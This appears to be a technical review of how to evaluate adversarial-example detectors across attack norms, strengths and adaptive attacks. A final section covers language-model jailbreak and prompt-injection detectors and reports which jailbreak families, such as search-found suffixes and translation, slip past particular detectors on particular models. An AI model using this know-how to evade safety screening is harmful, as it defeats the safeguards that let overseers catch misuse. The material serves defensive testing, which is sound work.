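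Much of the improvement in evenness comes from a single condition. At an L-infinity budget of 0.125, the set of attacks includes Square Attack, which alone lowers NSS's score to 9.4. The combination scored 91.2 against Square Attack and 88.9 against the whole set. Combining the networks also raised most of the other results, but left them about as uneven as before. Across the other 23 groups of attacks, the standard deviation is 14.4 for NSS and 13.5 for the combination. Detection of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack remained close to chance, at 53.4.

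On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the combination averaged 83 under L1, while NSS averaged only 38.5. Part of that gap is probably an error. In several tests, NSS caught 95% of attacks with 0.0% false alarms, which implies an AUROC of at least 95, but the published figure is 91.3. Its ROC curve seems to have stopped at a false-alarm rate of 91.3%, which would lower the AUROC by up to 8.7 points.

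The minimax argument also depends on at least one detector in the pool being good at detecting each attack. Granese and colleagues tested the combination on four attacks adapted from AutoAttack, and its AUROC stayed between 75.7 and 78.6 at every L-infinity budget from 0.03125 to 0.5. These scores are very even but far below the 95.9 it reached at its best L-infinity budget in the MEAD test. They also prove an upper bound on the error rate for new attacks. The bound includes the error rate on the old attacks plus a measure of how much the new attacks differ from the old ones. This measure runs from 0 to 2, and no error rate can exceed 1, so the bound becomes uninformative well before the two sets of attacks are completely different.

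### Choosing the strength of the training attacks

Changing the training budget affected the spread as much as combining detectors did. Granese and colleagues retrained the four networks at six L-infinity budgets. The table shows the combination's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 for five of those budgets.

| Training budget | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | No norm | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
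| 0.03125 | 73 | 75 | 67 | 85 | 6.4 |
| 0.0625 | 80 | 79 | 84 | 85 | 2.6 |
| 0.125 | 77 | 76 | 89 | 83 | 5.3 |
| 0.25 | 71 | 70 | 85 | 73 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 66 | 63 | 78 | 63 | 6.2 |

Their main results use 0.125, but training at 0.0625 halved the standard deviation again and raised the mean from 81.0 to 81.9. The combination lost 5 points under L-infinity and gained about 3 under both L1 and L2, where it had been weakest. Unlike the LID result, this improves the worst group as well as the spread.

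A tester shouldn't simply copy the value 0.0625. Picking the best of several budgets after seeing the test results overstates the detector's performance, so the tester should choose the budget using a separate set of attacks. The detector trained on the smallest budget also did badly, with an L-infinity average 22 points below that of the detector trained on 0.125. Metzen and colleagues had found that detectors trained on small budgets worked well on larger ones, but this evidently doesn't always hold.

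Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) prepares the classifier itself for attack strengths it hasn't seen. In ordinary adversarial training, an altered picture of a 3 keeps the label "3". CCAT instead moves the label gradually towards an even split between all ten digits as the alteration grows. The classifier should then become less confident as an attack moves further from the clean image. The hope is that its confidence stays low enough to trigger a rejection when an attack exceeds the training budget or uses a different norm.

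The drawback of CCAT is that an attacker could get it to reject almost every image by making tiny changes to each one, as Chen, Raghuram and colleagues showed on MNIST. Their results cover only one norm, so they are not evidence that CCAT makes detection more even between norms.

### Pairing signals that respond differently to strength

A detector might work across the whole range of attack budgets if it combines a signal that gets stronger as the budget grows with one that gets weaker. *A Few Large Shifts* builds such a detector from two tests of the classifier's internal activations, both trained only on clean images.

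Recovery testing starts from the last hidden layer and tries to rebuild the activations of earlier layers. Small networks learn to do this on clean images. An attack tends to disturb a few layers much more than the others, which breaks the usual relationship between layers and makes the rebuilding errors larger. If eₖ is the squared error for layer k, the score is

(log n − H) × log(average eₖ),

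where n is the number of layers rebuilt and H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax turns them into shares. The first factor is zero when the error is spread evenly, and largest when it is all in one layer.

Logit-layer testing makes slightly transformed copies of the image. The transformations are themselves the result of training, which favours those that change a clean image's internal activations while leaving its prediction stable. The test then compares the two effects:

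average over copies of [log(H(p) × Δℓ) − log Δz].

H(p) is the entropy of the prediction for the original image. Δℓ measures how far the prediction for the copy is from complete certainty in the original label, and Δz is the change in the internal activations. The score is high when the prediction is fragile compared with the activations.

To combine the two tests, the detector converts each score to its percentile among clean images, then to the matching point on a standard normal curve. A score at the median becomes 0, and one at the 97.7th percentile becomes 2. The detector then squares the two converted scores and adds them. Squaring makes unusually low scores count as suspicious too, which could help against attacked images that look safer than clean ones.

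On CIFAR-10, as the L-infinity budget rose from 0.01 to 0.1, the recovery-testing score generally improved and the logit-layer score often declined, while the combined score varied more smoothly than either. The decline fits the earlier finding that strong attacks remove signs of uncertainty. Logit-layer testing relies heavily on the entropy of the prediction, and removing that term lowered its AUROC against PGD from 98.6 to 59.4. The combined score's smoother variation is direct evidence of more even detection across strengths, though it covers only one norm, and the detectors had less training than in the main tests.

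The results across attack methods are less encouraging. These are AUROCs from the main tests.

| Dataset and attack | Recovery test | Logit-layer test | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 99.93 | 97.50 | 99.85 |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | 99.99 | 99.60 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack | 85.38 | 97.47 | 95.95 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 94.31 | 96.18 | 97.60 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 99.99 | 97.89 | 99.99 |
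| ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner | 92.18 | 94.06 | 91.19 |

The combination made up for most of the recovery test's weakness against Square Attack. But on CIFAR-10, the lowest score of the logit-layer test alone was 97.08, which was higher than the combination's lowest. On ImageNet, the combination had the highest mean, 96.3 against 96.0 for the logit-layer test, but its lowest score was below that of either test alone.

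The differences between attacks are larger at a fixed threshold. The results below are for the combined detector on CIFAR-10, with 5% false alarms and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The last column is a share of all attacked images.

| Attack | Flagged | Misclassified and not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 90.5% | 3.9% |
| AutoAttack | 88.9% | 11.1% |
| FGSM | 84.8% | 9.2% |

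FGSM has the lowest detection rate, but AutoAttack does more harm because it fools the classifier every time. The AutoAttack figures don't fit the reported AUROC of 99.99. Even when the threshold allowed 50% false alarms, the detector missed 6% of AutoAttack images, which limits its AUROC to at most 97. The two tests must have differed in a way that the published settings don't explain. The fixed-threshold figures are the safer guide for anyone deploying the detector.

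There is little evidence on norms. The combined detector had an AUROC of 98.05 against PGD under L2, compared with 99.47 under L-infinity. The L2 budget was 0.6, the smallest one tested at which the classifier got every image wrong. At 0.1, the classifier still got 40% right, and a detector is more likely to perform poorly against these weaker attacks.

### Testing batches instead of single images

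Weak attacks are hard to detect because each one changes the detector's score by less than scores typically vary between clean images. Averaging scores over many images reduces that variation. Suppose clean scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a weak attack raises the score by 0.5, and a strong one raises it by 2.5. A threshold set for 5% false alarms then gives these detection rates.

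| Test | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| One image at a time | 13% | 80% |
| Average of 50 images, all attacked | 97% | nearly 100% |
| Average of 50 images, 10 attacked | 17% | 97% |
| Average of 50 images, 1 attacked | 6% | 10% |

When every image in the batch is an attack, the detection gap between weak and strong attacks shrinks from 68 points to about 3. This improvement disappears when the attacker hides one altered image among 49 unaltered ones.

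*USAD* compares a batch with a reference set of clean images in two ways. Its variance test checks whether the classifier's internal activations are more or less spread out in the batch than in the reference set. The other test adds random noise to each image several times, measures how the activations vary, and compares these patterns between the two sets. USAD combines the two results, allowing for their correlation so that it doesn't count the same evidence twice. To set the threshold, it pools the batch with the clean images, splits the pool at random many times, and takes the 95th percentile of the resulting scores.

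With batches of 50 attacked images, USAD detected nearly every batch at L-infinity budgets of 4/255 and above, for all five attack methods. Each of its two tests, used alone, did so only from 6/255. Combining them therefore widened the range of strengths over which detection was both high and even. At 4/255, USAD also detected every batch of 10 PGD images, whereas the older SAMMD test detected 29% of those batches and 83% of batches of 50.

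Diluting the attacks has the effect that the simple model predicts. These are the shares of 50-image batches flagged, using PGD at 4/255.

| Attacked images in the batch | 50 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAD | 100% | 90% | 35% | 4% |
| Variance test alone | 100% | 99.8% | 78% | 6% |

With one attacked image in 50, the detection rate would presumably be close to the false-alarm rate. Batch testing therefore suits a service whose main risk is many attacks, such as someone trying thousands of altered images, but not one where a single successful attack is enough to cause the harm. Flagging a batch also doesn't show which images were altered, so the operator still needs another detector or a person to find them.

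### What the remedies cost

**Computation.** Granese and colleagues took an hour and 45 minutes to train each of their four networks, compared with three and a half minutes for NSS. Once trained, the combination ran faster than NSS, taking 5 seconds per attack instead of 20. *A Few Large Shifts* used a detector that added 2.59 million parameters to a classifier with 1.73 million, but a version about a sixth of the detector's size lost less than 0.3 points of AUROC in a test on PGD. USAD must run several noisy copies of every image through the classifier, and it can't produce a result until a batch has arrived.

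A detector that learns what clean images look like may raise false alarms on clean images that differ from the ones it learned from. *A Few Large Shifts* measured this with a threshold set for 5% false alarms on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

| Change to clean images | False alarms, original threshold | False alarms, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Random noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
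| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

Setting a new threshold on images with the same change brought the rate back to about 5%, but a deployer can only do that after noticing the change. USAD has a similar weakness, because it tests whether a batch differs from the reference set, not whether the difference is malicious.

Adding detectors to a minimax combination can raise or lower the false-alarm rate. In one SVHN test, adding NSS to the four networks raised the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 6% to 13%. In the corresponding CIFAR-10 test, it lowered the rate from 8.0% to 6.3%.

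Combined detectors often perform worse than a specialized detector on the attacks it handles best. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 0.0625, NSS had an AUROC of 96.0, while the minimax combination had 92.0. Of the batches with 10 attacked images, USAD detected fewer than half as many as its variance test did on its own.

*A Few Large Shifts* combines two scores by summing their squares. If the scores are independent for clean images, the threshold for 5% false alarms is 5.99. An image with a median score on one test must then reach √5.99 = 2.45 on the other, which is the 99.3rd percentile of clean images. If the detector used only that second test and flagged high scores, the 95th percentile would be enough. The combination therefore makes an attack that shows up on only one test harder to catch, although an attack that shows up on both can be caught with a less extreme score on each.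 A tester should run each component alone under the same conditions before adopting the combination.

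## Testing beyond fixed attacks

Most of the results so far come from fixed attacks, which aren't designed to evade the detector. A test can cover three norms, ten budgets and five attack methods and still leave out attackers who try to lower the detector's score. Suppose detector C catches 95% of attacks in each of 20 fixed conditions, while detector D's detection rate ranges from 75% to 98%. Attackers who know how both detectors work might get 90% of their attacks past C and 40% past D. D is much better against these attackers, but the fixed-attack results would lead a deployer to choose C.

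Real detectors have shown gaps this large. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) re-examined a detector with a published robust accuracy of 99% (100% minus the robust error with detection). The original attack did not account for the detector, and one that did cut robust accuracy to below 12%.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) surveyed ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and concluded that adversarial examples are much harder to detect than researchers had thought. Tramèr (2021) reviewed 14 detectors in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* and found that developers had tested the vast majority only on fixed attacks. Stronger attacks have since broken several of them.

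A single adaptive attack may also be too weak to expose a detector's flaws. Roth and colleagues ran one against their own noise-based detector, and other researchers later broke the detector with stronger attacks. Testers therefore need a way to check the evaluation.

### Planting a weakness that the attack should find

When an attack fails, either the system is robust or the attack is bad, and the detection rate looks the same in both cases. Zimmermann and colleagues tell the two apart by modifying the classifier so that a successful attack is certain to exist, then checking whether the evaluation's own attack finds it. With a detector, the test works like this for each image:

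1. Make many slightly altered copies of the image well inside the budget, and at least one copy exactly at the edge of the budget. Keep an edge copy only if the detector passes it.
2. Keep the detector and the classifier's internal layers, but train a new final layer that puts the inner copies in one class and the edge copies in another. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
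3. Run the attack on the modified system. The edge copy changes the label and passes the detector, so a competent attack should find it or something similar.
4. Try about as many random alterations as the attack had steps, to see how easy the task is.

The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95.

An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this test, because the detector's developers tuned it for the original classifier and it may flag very little in the modified system. The attack must therefore also pass an inverted test, which adds edge copies that the detector does flag and requires the attack to find an image that both changes the label and sets off the detector.

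The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed, including those of all three detectors. The attack on the detector with 99% robust accuracy scored 0.26 on the first test and 0.63 on the inverted one. For one defence without a detector, the attack found the planted weakness in only 4% of images because of a coding error. Fixing the error and adding steps raised the attack's score to 1.0 and reduced the defence's robust accuracy from 60% to 1% or less.

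The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluation used it to move images away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so the attack sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The planted task can't reveal this error because the modified classifier makes no mistakes on clean images. In the other evaluation, random alterations succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to be very informative.

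The test can also be too hard. Four of the improved attacks scored below 0.95 on it even though they broke the defences they targeted. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the attack's success rate with that of random alterations. If random alterations do nearly as well, or if the attack does not succeed on any version, the evaluation is not good evidence of robustness.

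When testing for evenness, it makes sense to repeat this check in every condition. An attack tuned at 8/255 may work badly at 2/255, which would make the detector look especially good against small alterations. All 13 defences dealt with L-infinity attacks, so the check has been tried less under other norms.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

The other check, which needs no new attack, compares a claim about a detector with what the best classifiers can do. It uses a theorem that Tramèr proved for any norm.

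Treat the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. Call the system robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every alteration of size ε or less, it either gives the correct label or rejects. Tramèr uses this system to build a classifier that never rejects anything. Given an input z, which may be an altered version of x, the classifier does the following:

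1. Run the system on z. If it gives a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects z, search all the images within ε/2 of z for one that the system accepts, and output the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Now suppose the system is robust on x at distance ε, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to make z.

- If the system accepts z, the label is correct, because z is within ε of x.
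- If the system rejects z, the search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the system accepts x.
- The search might find a different image, x′. The distance from x to z is at most ε/2, and so is the distance from z to x′. By the triangle inequality, x′ is within ε of x. The system accepts x′, so its label for x′ must be correct.

For each image on which the system is robust, the new classifier is therefore correct on every alteration up to ε/2, so its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as the system's at ε.

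Error-correcting codes work similarly. If a code can detect any two errors in a message, it can correct any single error by choosing the nearest valid message.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a system that is robust at ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. Let x be a clean image on which the classifier is robust, and suppose the system accepted an image z within ε of x and gave it the wrong label. Every image within ε/2 of z would then have that wrong label, including the one halfway between z and x. But the halfway image is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so this can't happen. The tradeoff is that the system raises false alarms on clean images where the classifier isn't robust.

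Nobody could run Tramèr's classifier in practice because step 2 would require searching an enormous number of images. Its existence would prove little if impractical classifiers can be far more robust than practical ones. Tramèr replies that a shortage of training data, rather than computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers, and that this construction needs no extra data. Current evidence supports this argument but doesn't prove it. A detector that implies a record-breaking classifier could be a breakthrough, but more likely its evaluation was flawed.

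The proof requires a measure of size that obeys the triangle inequality, as L1, L2 and L-infinity do. The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches because their usual measure, the number of neighbouring pixels changed, doesn't obey it.

### Judging a detection claim at each budget

To use the theorem, a tester first has to turn a detector's error rates into a robust accuracy. Tramèr adds up everything that can go wrong:

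robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false-alarm rate − miss rate − classifier's error on clean images.

This is a cautious estimate, because it counts an image twice if, for example, the classifier mislabels it and the detector also flags it. When attacks often fail, the undetected success rate gives a closer estimate than the miss rate.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels 6% of clean images and its detector has a 5% false-alarm rate. The robust accuracy is then at least 89% minus the detector's miss rate. The table compares this bound with the robust accuracy of the best classifiers Tramèr found in 2021. The last column shows the highest detection rate against the strongest possible attack that would not imply a better classifier than those.

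| L-infinity budget for the detector | Half that budget | Best classifier's robust accuracy at half the budget | Highest plausible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 2/255 | 85% | 96% |
| 8/255 | 4/255 | 79% | 90% |
| 20/255 | 10/255 | 59% | 70% |
| 26/255 | 13/255 | 44% | 55% |

If a claim covers all attacks, a flat 95% detection rate would be believable at 4/255 but not at 8/255 or above. Uniform detection across a wide range of budgets is therefore a reason to doubt such a claim. The same curve is believable for fixed attacks, where the theorem sets no limit. A tester should replace the third column with current figures, because classifiers may have improved since 2021.

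Of the 14 detectors Tramèr reviewed, 12 had published results that implied a classifier better than the best available.

| Detector | Dataset | Budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| KD-BU | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
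| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues' detector | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |

Roth and colleagues' result, in the last row, was plausible, but stronger attacks still broke the detector. This comparison can therefore identify claims that are too good to be true, but passing it doesn't confirm that a claim is correct.

An adaptive evaluation can fail the check as well. In 2021, Raghuram and colleagues tested a detector on MNIST against adaptive attacks with L2 perturbations of up to 8.9. Tramèr points out that this is much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget could turn most images into another digit, so a miss rate of 5% or less must mean the attack was poor.

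### Certified detection

A certified detector comes with a proof that it flags every alteration that changes the classifier's label and stays within a stated budget under a stated norm, however the attacker found it. The proof places no limit on false alarms.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* builds such a detector from the classifier's margin (the difference between its two highest logits) and its Lipschitz constant L. If an attacker changes the image by an L2 distance of ε, the logits move a distance of at most L × ε.

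To change the label, the attack has to wipe out the clean image's margin and then build up a margin for the wrong class. As in Kalita and Singh's proof, the gap between two logits can change by at most √2 times the distance the logits move, so

clean margin + attacked margin ≤ √2 × L × ε.

The clean margin can't be negative, so the attacked image's margin is at most √2 × L × ε. The detector flags every input with a margin up to that size. With L = 1, the threshold is 0.14 for a budget ε of 0.1 and 1.41 for a budget of 1.0. The larger threshold will flag many more clean images.

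L is known for some specially built networks but is too hard to calculate for ordinary ones. The paper's two practical detectors estimate it separately for each input, so their guarantee covers only the attacks for which the estimate is large enough. The table shows results for the simpler of these two on MNIST. It also shows results on CIFAR-10 for a fully certified detector, which uses a network with a known L. Both detectors in the table caught every attack in these tests.

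| Declared L2 budget | False alarms, MNIST, estimated L | False alarms, CIFAR-10, known L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | – |
| 0.5 | 8% | 58.5% |
| 1.0 | 17% | 95% |
| 3.0 | 81% | – |

Again, the flat detection curve is only informative alongside the false-alarm curve. At a budget of 3.0 on MNIST, the detector's false-alarm rate is 81%. Flagging 81% of images at random would catch 81% of attacks, so the detector catches only 19 percentage points more than random flagging would.

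The deployer has to choose the declared budget. If at most 5% false alarms are acceptable, the deployer could declare a budget of at most about 0.3 for the MNIST detector, and not even 0.1 for the CIFAR-10 detector. A fair test would then keep the declared budget fixed and run attacks both below and above it, because the guarantee doesn't cover larger alterations. The false-alarm rate also depends on the classifier. For the other practical detector on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.5, adversarial training cut the false-alarm rate from 93.6% to 32.2%, while detection stayed above 99%.

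The false-alarm rates reported for the fully certified detector may be too low. By the paper's formulas, this detector's rule is the same as flagging any input whose certified radius is below the budget. The paper also tests that radius rule separately on the same kind of network and reports 22% false alarms at a budget of 0.1, about twice the rate reported for the detector. The two tests probably used different constants.

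An adaptive attack, designed to target the detector, also made the simpler practical detector perform less evenly. These are its detection rates on ImageNet against BIM, a fixed attack, and against the adaptive attack.

| Declared L2 budget | BIM | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 87.4% |
| 0.3 | 99.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 94.0% |
| 1.0 | 99.8% | 98.8% |

The gap between the best and worst budgets grew from 0.3 points to 11.4. The harm was limited, since at most 2.8% of attempts both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. On CIFAR-10, no attempts did both, but the share of attacks covered by the formal guarantee fell from 76% to 9% at a budget of 0.1. A more careful estimate of L raised that share to 98%, but it required more computation and raised the false alarm rate by about 2 points. Checking whether the guarantee covers a particular attack requires the original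 clean image, so an operator can't do it for an image from outside.

### Which norms the guarantee covers

The L2 guarantee also covers some attacks measured in other norms. An alteration's L2 norm is never more than its L1 norm, so a detector certified for an L2 budget of ε also covers L1 attacks up to ε. The earlier geometric conversion extends the guarantee to L-infinity attacks up to ε/√d, where d is the number of values in the image.

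These extensions are small. On CIFAR-10, an L2 budget of 0.1 covers L1 attacks up to 0.1, a fiftieth of the smallest L1 budget in the MEAD test. It also covers L-infinity attacks up to about 0.5/255, less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. When the researchers adapted one of their practical detectors to L-infinity directly, it caught 99.5% of attacks at 1.5/255 with a false alarm rate of 80%, and all attacks at 2/255 with a false alarm rate of 90.5%.

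Certified results closely fit Tramèr's theorem, which predicts that a system allowed to reject inputs can reach about the same robust accuracy at twice the budget. The best certified classifier in Tramèr's review had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and a certified system with a detector reached 37% at 8/255.

"Provable" can also have a weaker meaning. Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, compare an image's neighbours in two representations, one of which rounds every pixel value to a nearby prime number. They prove that, under certain assumptions, L-infinity attacks tend to make the two representations disagree. This result gives reason to expect good detection overall, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch every attack up to a given size.

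### When the alteration targets the detector itself

Detectors of AI-generated pictures are a useful comparison because the attacker has no separate classifier to fool and uses the whole perturbation budget against the detector.

In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) built a public set of altered pictures for testing such detectors. They altered 4,800 real photographs and 19,200 generated pictures, each to mislead seven detectors at once, at three L-infinity budgets. They then tested nine other detectors on the altered pictures. These are the AUROCs for five of those nine.

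| Detector | Unaltered | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| DINOv2-Reg | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

DDA was the best of the nine detectors on unaltered pictures but one of the two worst under attack. In a related test on the original seven detectors, the attack reduced AUROC by 65% to 87% on average, while random noise of a similar size reduced it by 10% to 16%.

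RAID is still a mild test, because its images were made without access to the detector under test. When the researchers attacked each of the seven original detectors directly, AUROC was at most 0.03 at 8/255, 0.05 at 16/255 and 0.07 at 32/255. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore treat a poor result on RAID as strong evidence that a detector isn't robust, and a good result as encouraging but inconclusive.

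Detection gets worse here as the budget grows, whereas many detectors in earlier sections improved. A fixed attack uses a larger budget to fool the classifier, which can leave a more visible trace. An attacker who knows the detector can avoid that, because every alteration allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. If the detector's threshold stays the same, the best possible attack's undetected success rate therefore can't fall as the budget grows. A tester who sees an adaptive attack's rate fall can conclude that the attack isn't finding the best alterations.

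*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) reports a similar decline in three detectors that rely on autoencoders. An image generator's own autoencoder can usually reconstruct that generator's images more accurately than real photographs, so these detectors treat a low reconstruction error as a sign of a generated image. MagNet instead treats a high error as suspicious. An alteration that raises the error would therefore make an image easier for MagNet to flag, but would hide a generated image from these detectors.

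The researchers altered only the generated pictures, using L-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 10/255. AUROC generally fell to 0.5 or below by the time the budget reached 3/255 or 4/255. The test used only 300 generated pictures and 100 real ones, but the pattern was similar for all three detectors and three image generators.

There were some exceptions. With one type of attack and one autoencoder, the AUROC of two detectors levelled off at around 0.4 and then rose slightly. One detector has an optional second score, based on how well the generator's diffusion model can restore the picture. This score was close to chance at small budgets and became more useful as the budget grew. But Demchenko and colleagues had aimed their attacks at the autoencoder, so for the second score these were fixed attacks.

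## Applying the method to language-model detectors

Detectors also screen inputs to language models. Some look for jailbreaks and others for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model reads for someone else. These detectors also produce scores, so a tester can set a threshold on ordinary inputs, keep it fixed and count the flagged attacks in each condition. Defining the conditions is the hard part, because text has no obvious norm.

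### Replacing norm and strength

The nearest equivalent of a norm is the attack family, or the kind of trick the attacker uses. Examples include translating the request into another language, rewording it persuasively, and adding a suffix found by automated search. The counterparts of strength are the number of attempts, the computation spent on improving the prompt, the prompt's length, and the number of turns in the conversation.

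None of these gives a common scale. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) ran two automated attack methods on the same 100 harmful objectives. The first needed 30 queries per objective to succeed on half of them, and the second needed 131. A tester could treat those two budgets as equal, as with norms matched by success rate, but could not match the methods this way above a 54% success rate. At the limit of 256 queries, the first method had succeeded on 84% of the objectives and the second on 54%.

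*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes comparing very different attacks by the total computation used across all their steps. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 2NL arithmetic operations, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 trillion to process 1,000 tokens. *Fair ASR* (2026) objects that outsiders generally can't calculate this for closed models, and that a single total hides different practical limits. It counts calls to the target model instead. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) had already objected that a ready-made jailbreak copied from the internet registers as no effort. For testing a detector, calls are probably the most useful unit, because each call is another chance to flag the attacker.

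Text also has no useful equivalent of a ball, the set of all inputs within a given distance of an original. Certified detectors' guarantees and Tramèr's theorem both apply to every image in a ball. Distances between texts, such as the number of characters changed, track meaning badly. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a translation changes nearly every word and keeps the meaning. Someone writing a jailbreak also has no need to stay close to an original. A test therefore covers the attack families on its list and gives little evidence about a new one.

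There is also no obvious strongest case to test, and attack families have no order. An attacker allowed up to ten turns can stop after one, so a higher limit can only help the attacker. But a test set in which every conversation has exactly ten turns may be easier or harder to detect than a set of single prompts, so the tester has to try both.

### An early benchmark for text

Detection was already uneven for attacks on text classifiers. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) introduced STAKEOUT, a benchmark built from nine attacks, three datasets and classifiers based on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. The classifiers labeled the sentiment of a text or the topic of a news story. The attacks inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced words and characters until the label changed, while trying to preserve the meaning.

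On one sentiment dataset, the false-alarm rate at 90% detection ranged from under 10% for one attack to over 70% for another. The hardest attacks to detect also varied by classifier, and one that was hard to detect with BERT was easy with RoBERTa. Attacks that replaced whole words were harder to detect than those that changed characters.

The choice of clean texts mattered nearly as much as the attack. On another dataset, drawing a different clean sample changed the false-alarm rate by more than 30 points for two of the attacks. AUROC was much steadier, even when the false-alarm rate changed a lot. When Colombo and colleagues changed which layer of BERT one detector read, its average AUROC rose only from 88.8 to 90.1, but its false-alarm rate fell from 50% to 32%.

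### Twelve jailbreak families

Tehabsim and colleagues came close to running a full evenness test for jailbreaks. They tested five detectors, four of which use a language model's internal signals. Of these four, MTK was one, and the others were GradSafe, which compares a prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts, HiddenDetect, which checks the hidden layers for signs of refusal, and a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on internal activations. The fifth detector was a baseline that measures perplexity, or how improbable the text is according to a language model.

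The experiments used four chat models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and twelve published jailbreak families. The table groups the families by kind and gives MTK's detection rate for each family, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms on real users' prompts.

| Kind of attack | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix found by search | 11%, 43% | 0.2%, 95% | 100%, 88% | 3%, 92% |
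| Translation | 3% | 75% | 69% | 11% |
| Evolved templates | 94% | 96% | 11% | 74% |
| Request split into parts | 58% | 86% | 12% | 79% |
| Prompts collected from users | 96% | 94% | 94% | 73% |
| Refinement by another model | 77%, 80% | 83%, 92% | 91%, 82% | 73%, 82% |
| Persuasive rewording | 74%, 68%, 24% | 68%, 73%, 41% | 37%, 59%, 32% | 53%, 48%, 27% |
| Prompts from a jailbreak benchmark | 55% | 88% | 55% | 51% |
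| Mean of the twelve families | 57% | 74% | 61% | 55% |

A detector's weak spots change with the model it protects. MTK caught 94% of the evolved templates on Llama-2 and 11% on Mistral, so a deployer who switches models needs to retest the detector even if it hasn't changed.

AUROC would have revealed few of these gaps. As described earlier, MTK mostly missed SAA, the first suffix family in the table, on Llama-2 despite an AUROC of 0.942. For the evolved templates on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.925. The equal-variance normal model predicts a detection rate of 65% from that AUROC, but MTK caught 10.8%.

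The other detectors had similar gaps. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a language model, at least one family with 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of 0.85 or higher but a detection rate below 20%. Nine such pairings remain when SAA is excluded, and translation is among the poorly detected families in eight of them. At a 1% false-alarm rate, no internal detector had a mean detection rate above 41.6% across the families, though the best mean AUROC was 0.962.

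The perplexity baseline caught on average only 12% to 25% of attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. But it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, including Llama-2 and Llama-3, where MTK missed most of them. Adding it to MTK could therefore help, with little extra compute. It would be a poor detector on its own. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025), perplexity had an AUROC of 0.96 on some jailbreak templates but 0.008 on another, whose prompts nearly always had lower perplexity than the harmless ones.

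### How many conditions are there really?

The twelve families cover only eight kinds of attack. Three of them, for example, use the same persuasion method with different models doing the rewording. Giving each kind equal weight would raise MTK's average on Llama-3 from 74% to 79%. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates the dollar cost of finding a working jailbreak, similarly distinguishes a model with ten independent vulnerabilities, which is cheaper to break, from one with a single vulnerability padded to look like ten.

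The same problem can occur within a family. The published SAA prompts share one underlying request and differ mainly in their suffixes, so 500 of them carry much less information than 500 separate requests. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a second set with 850 different requests. MTK caught 11.2% of these on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3, so the weakness was not limited to one request. When they removed the suffix, detection rose to 93.5% and 96.9%, which shows that on these two models the suffix kept MTK from flagging requests it would otherwise have caught.

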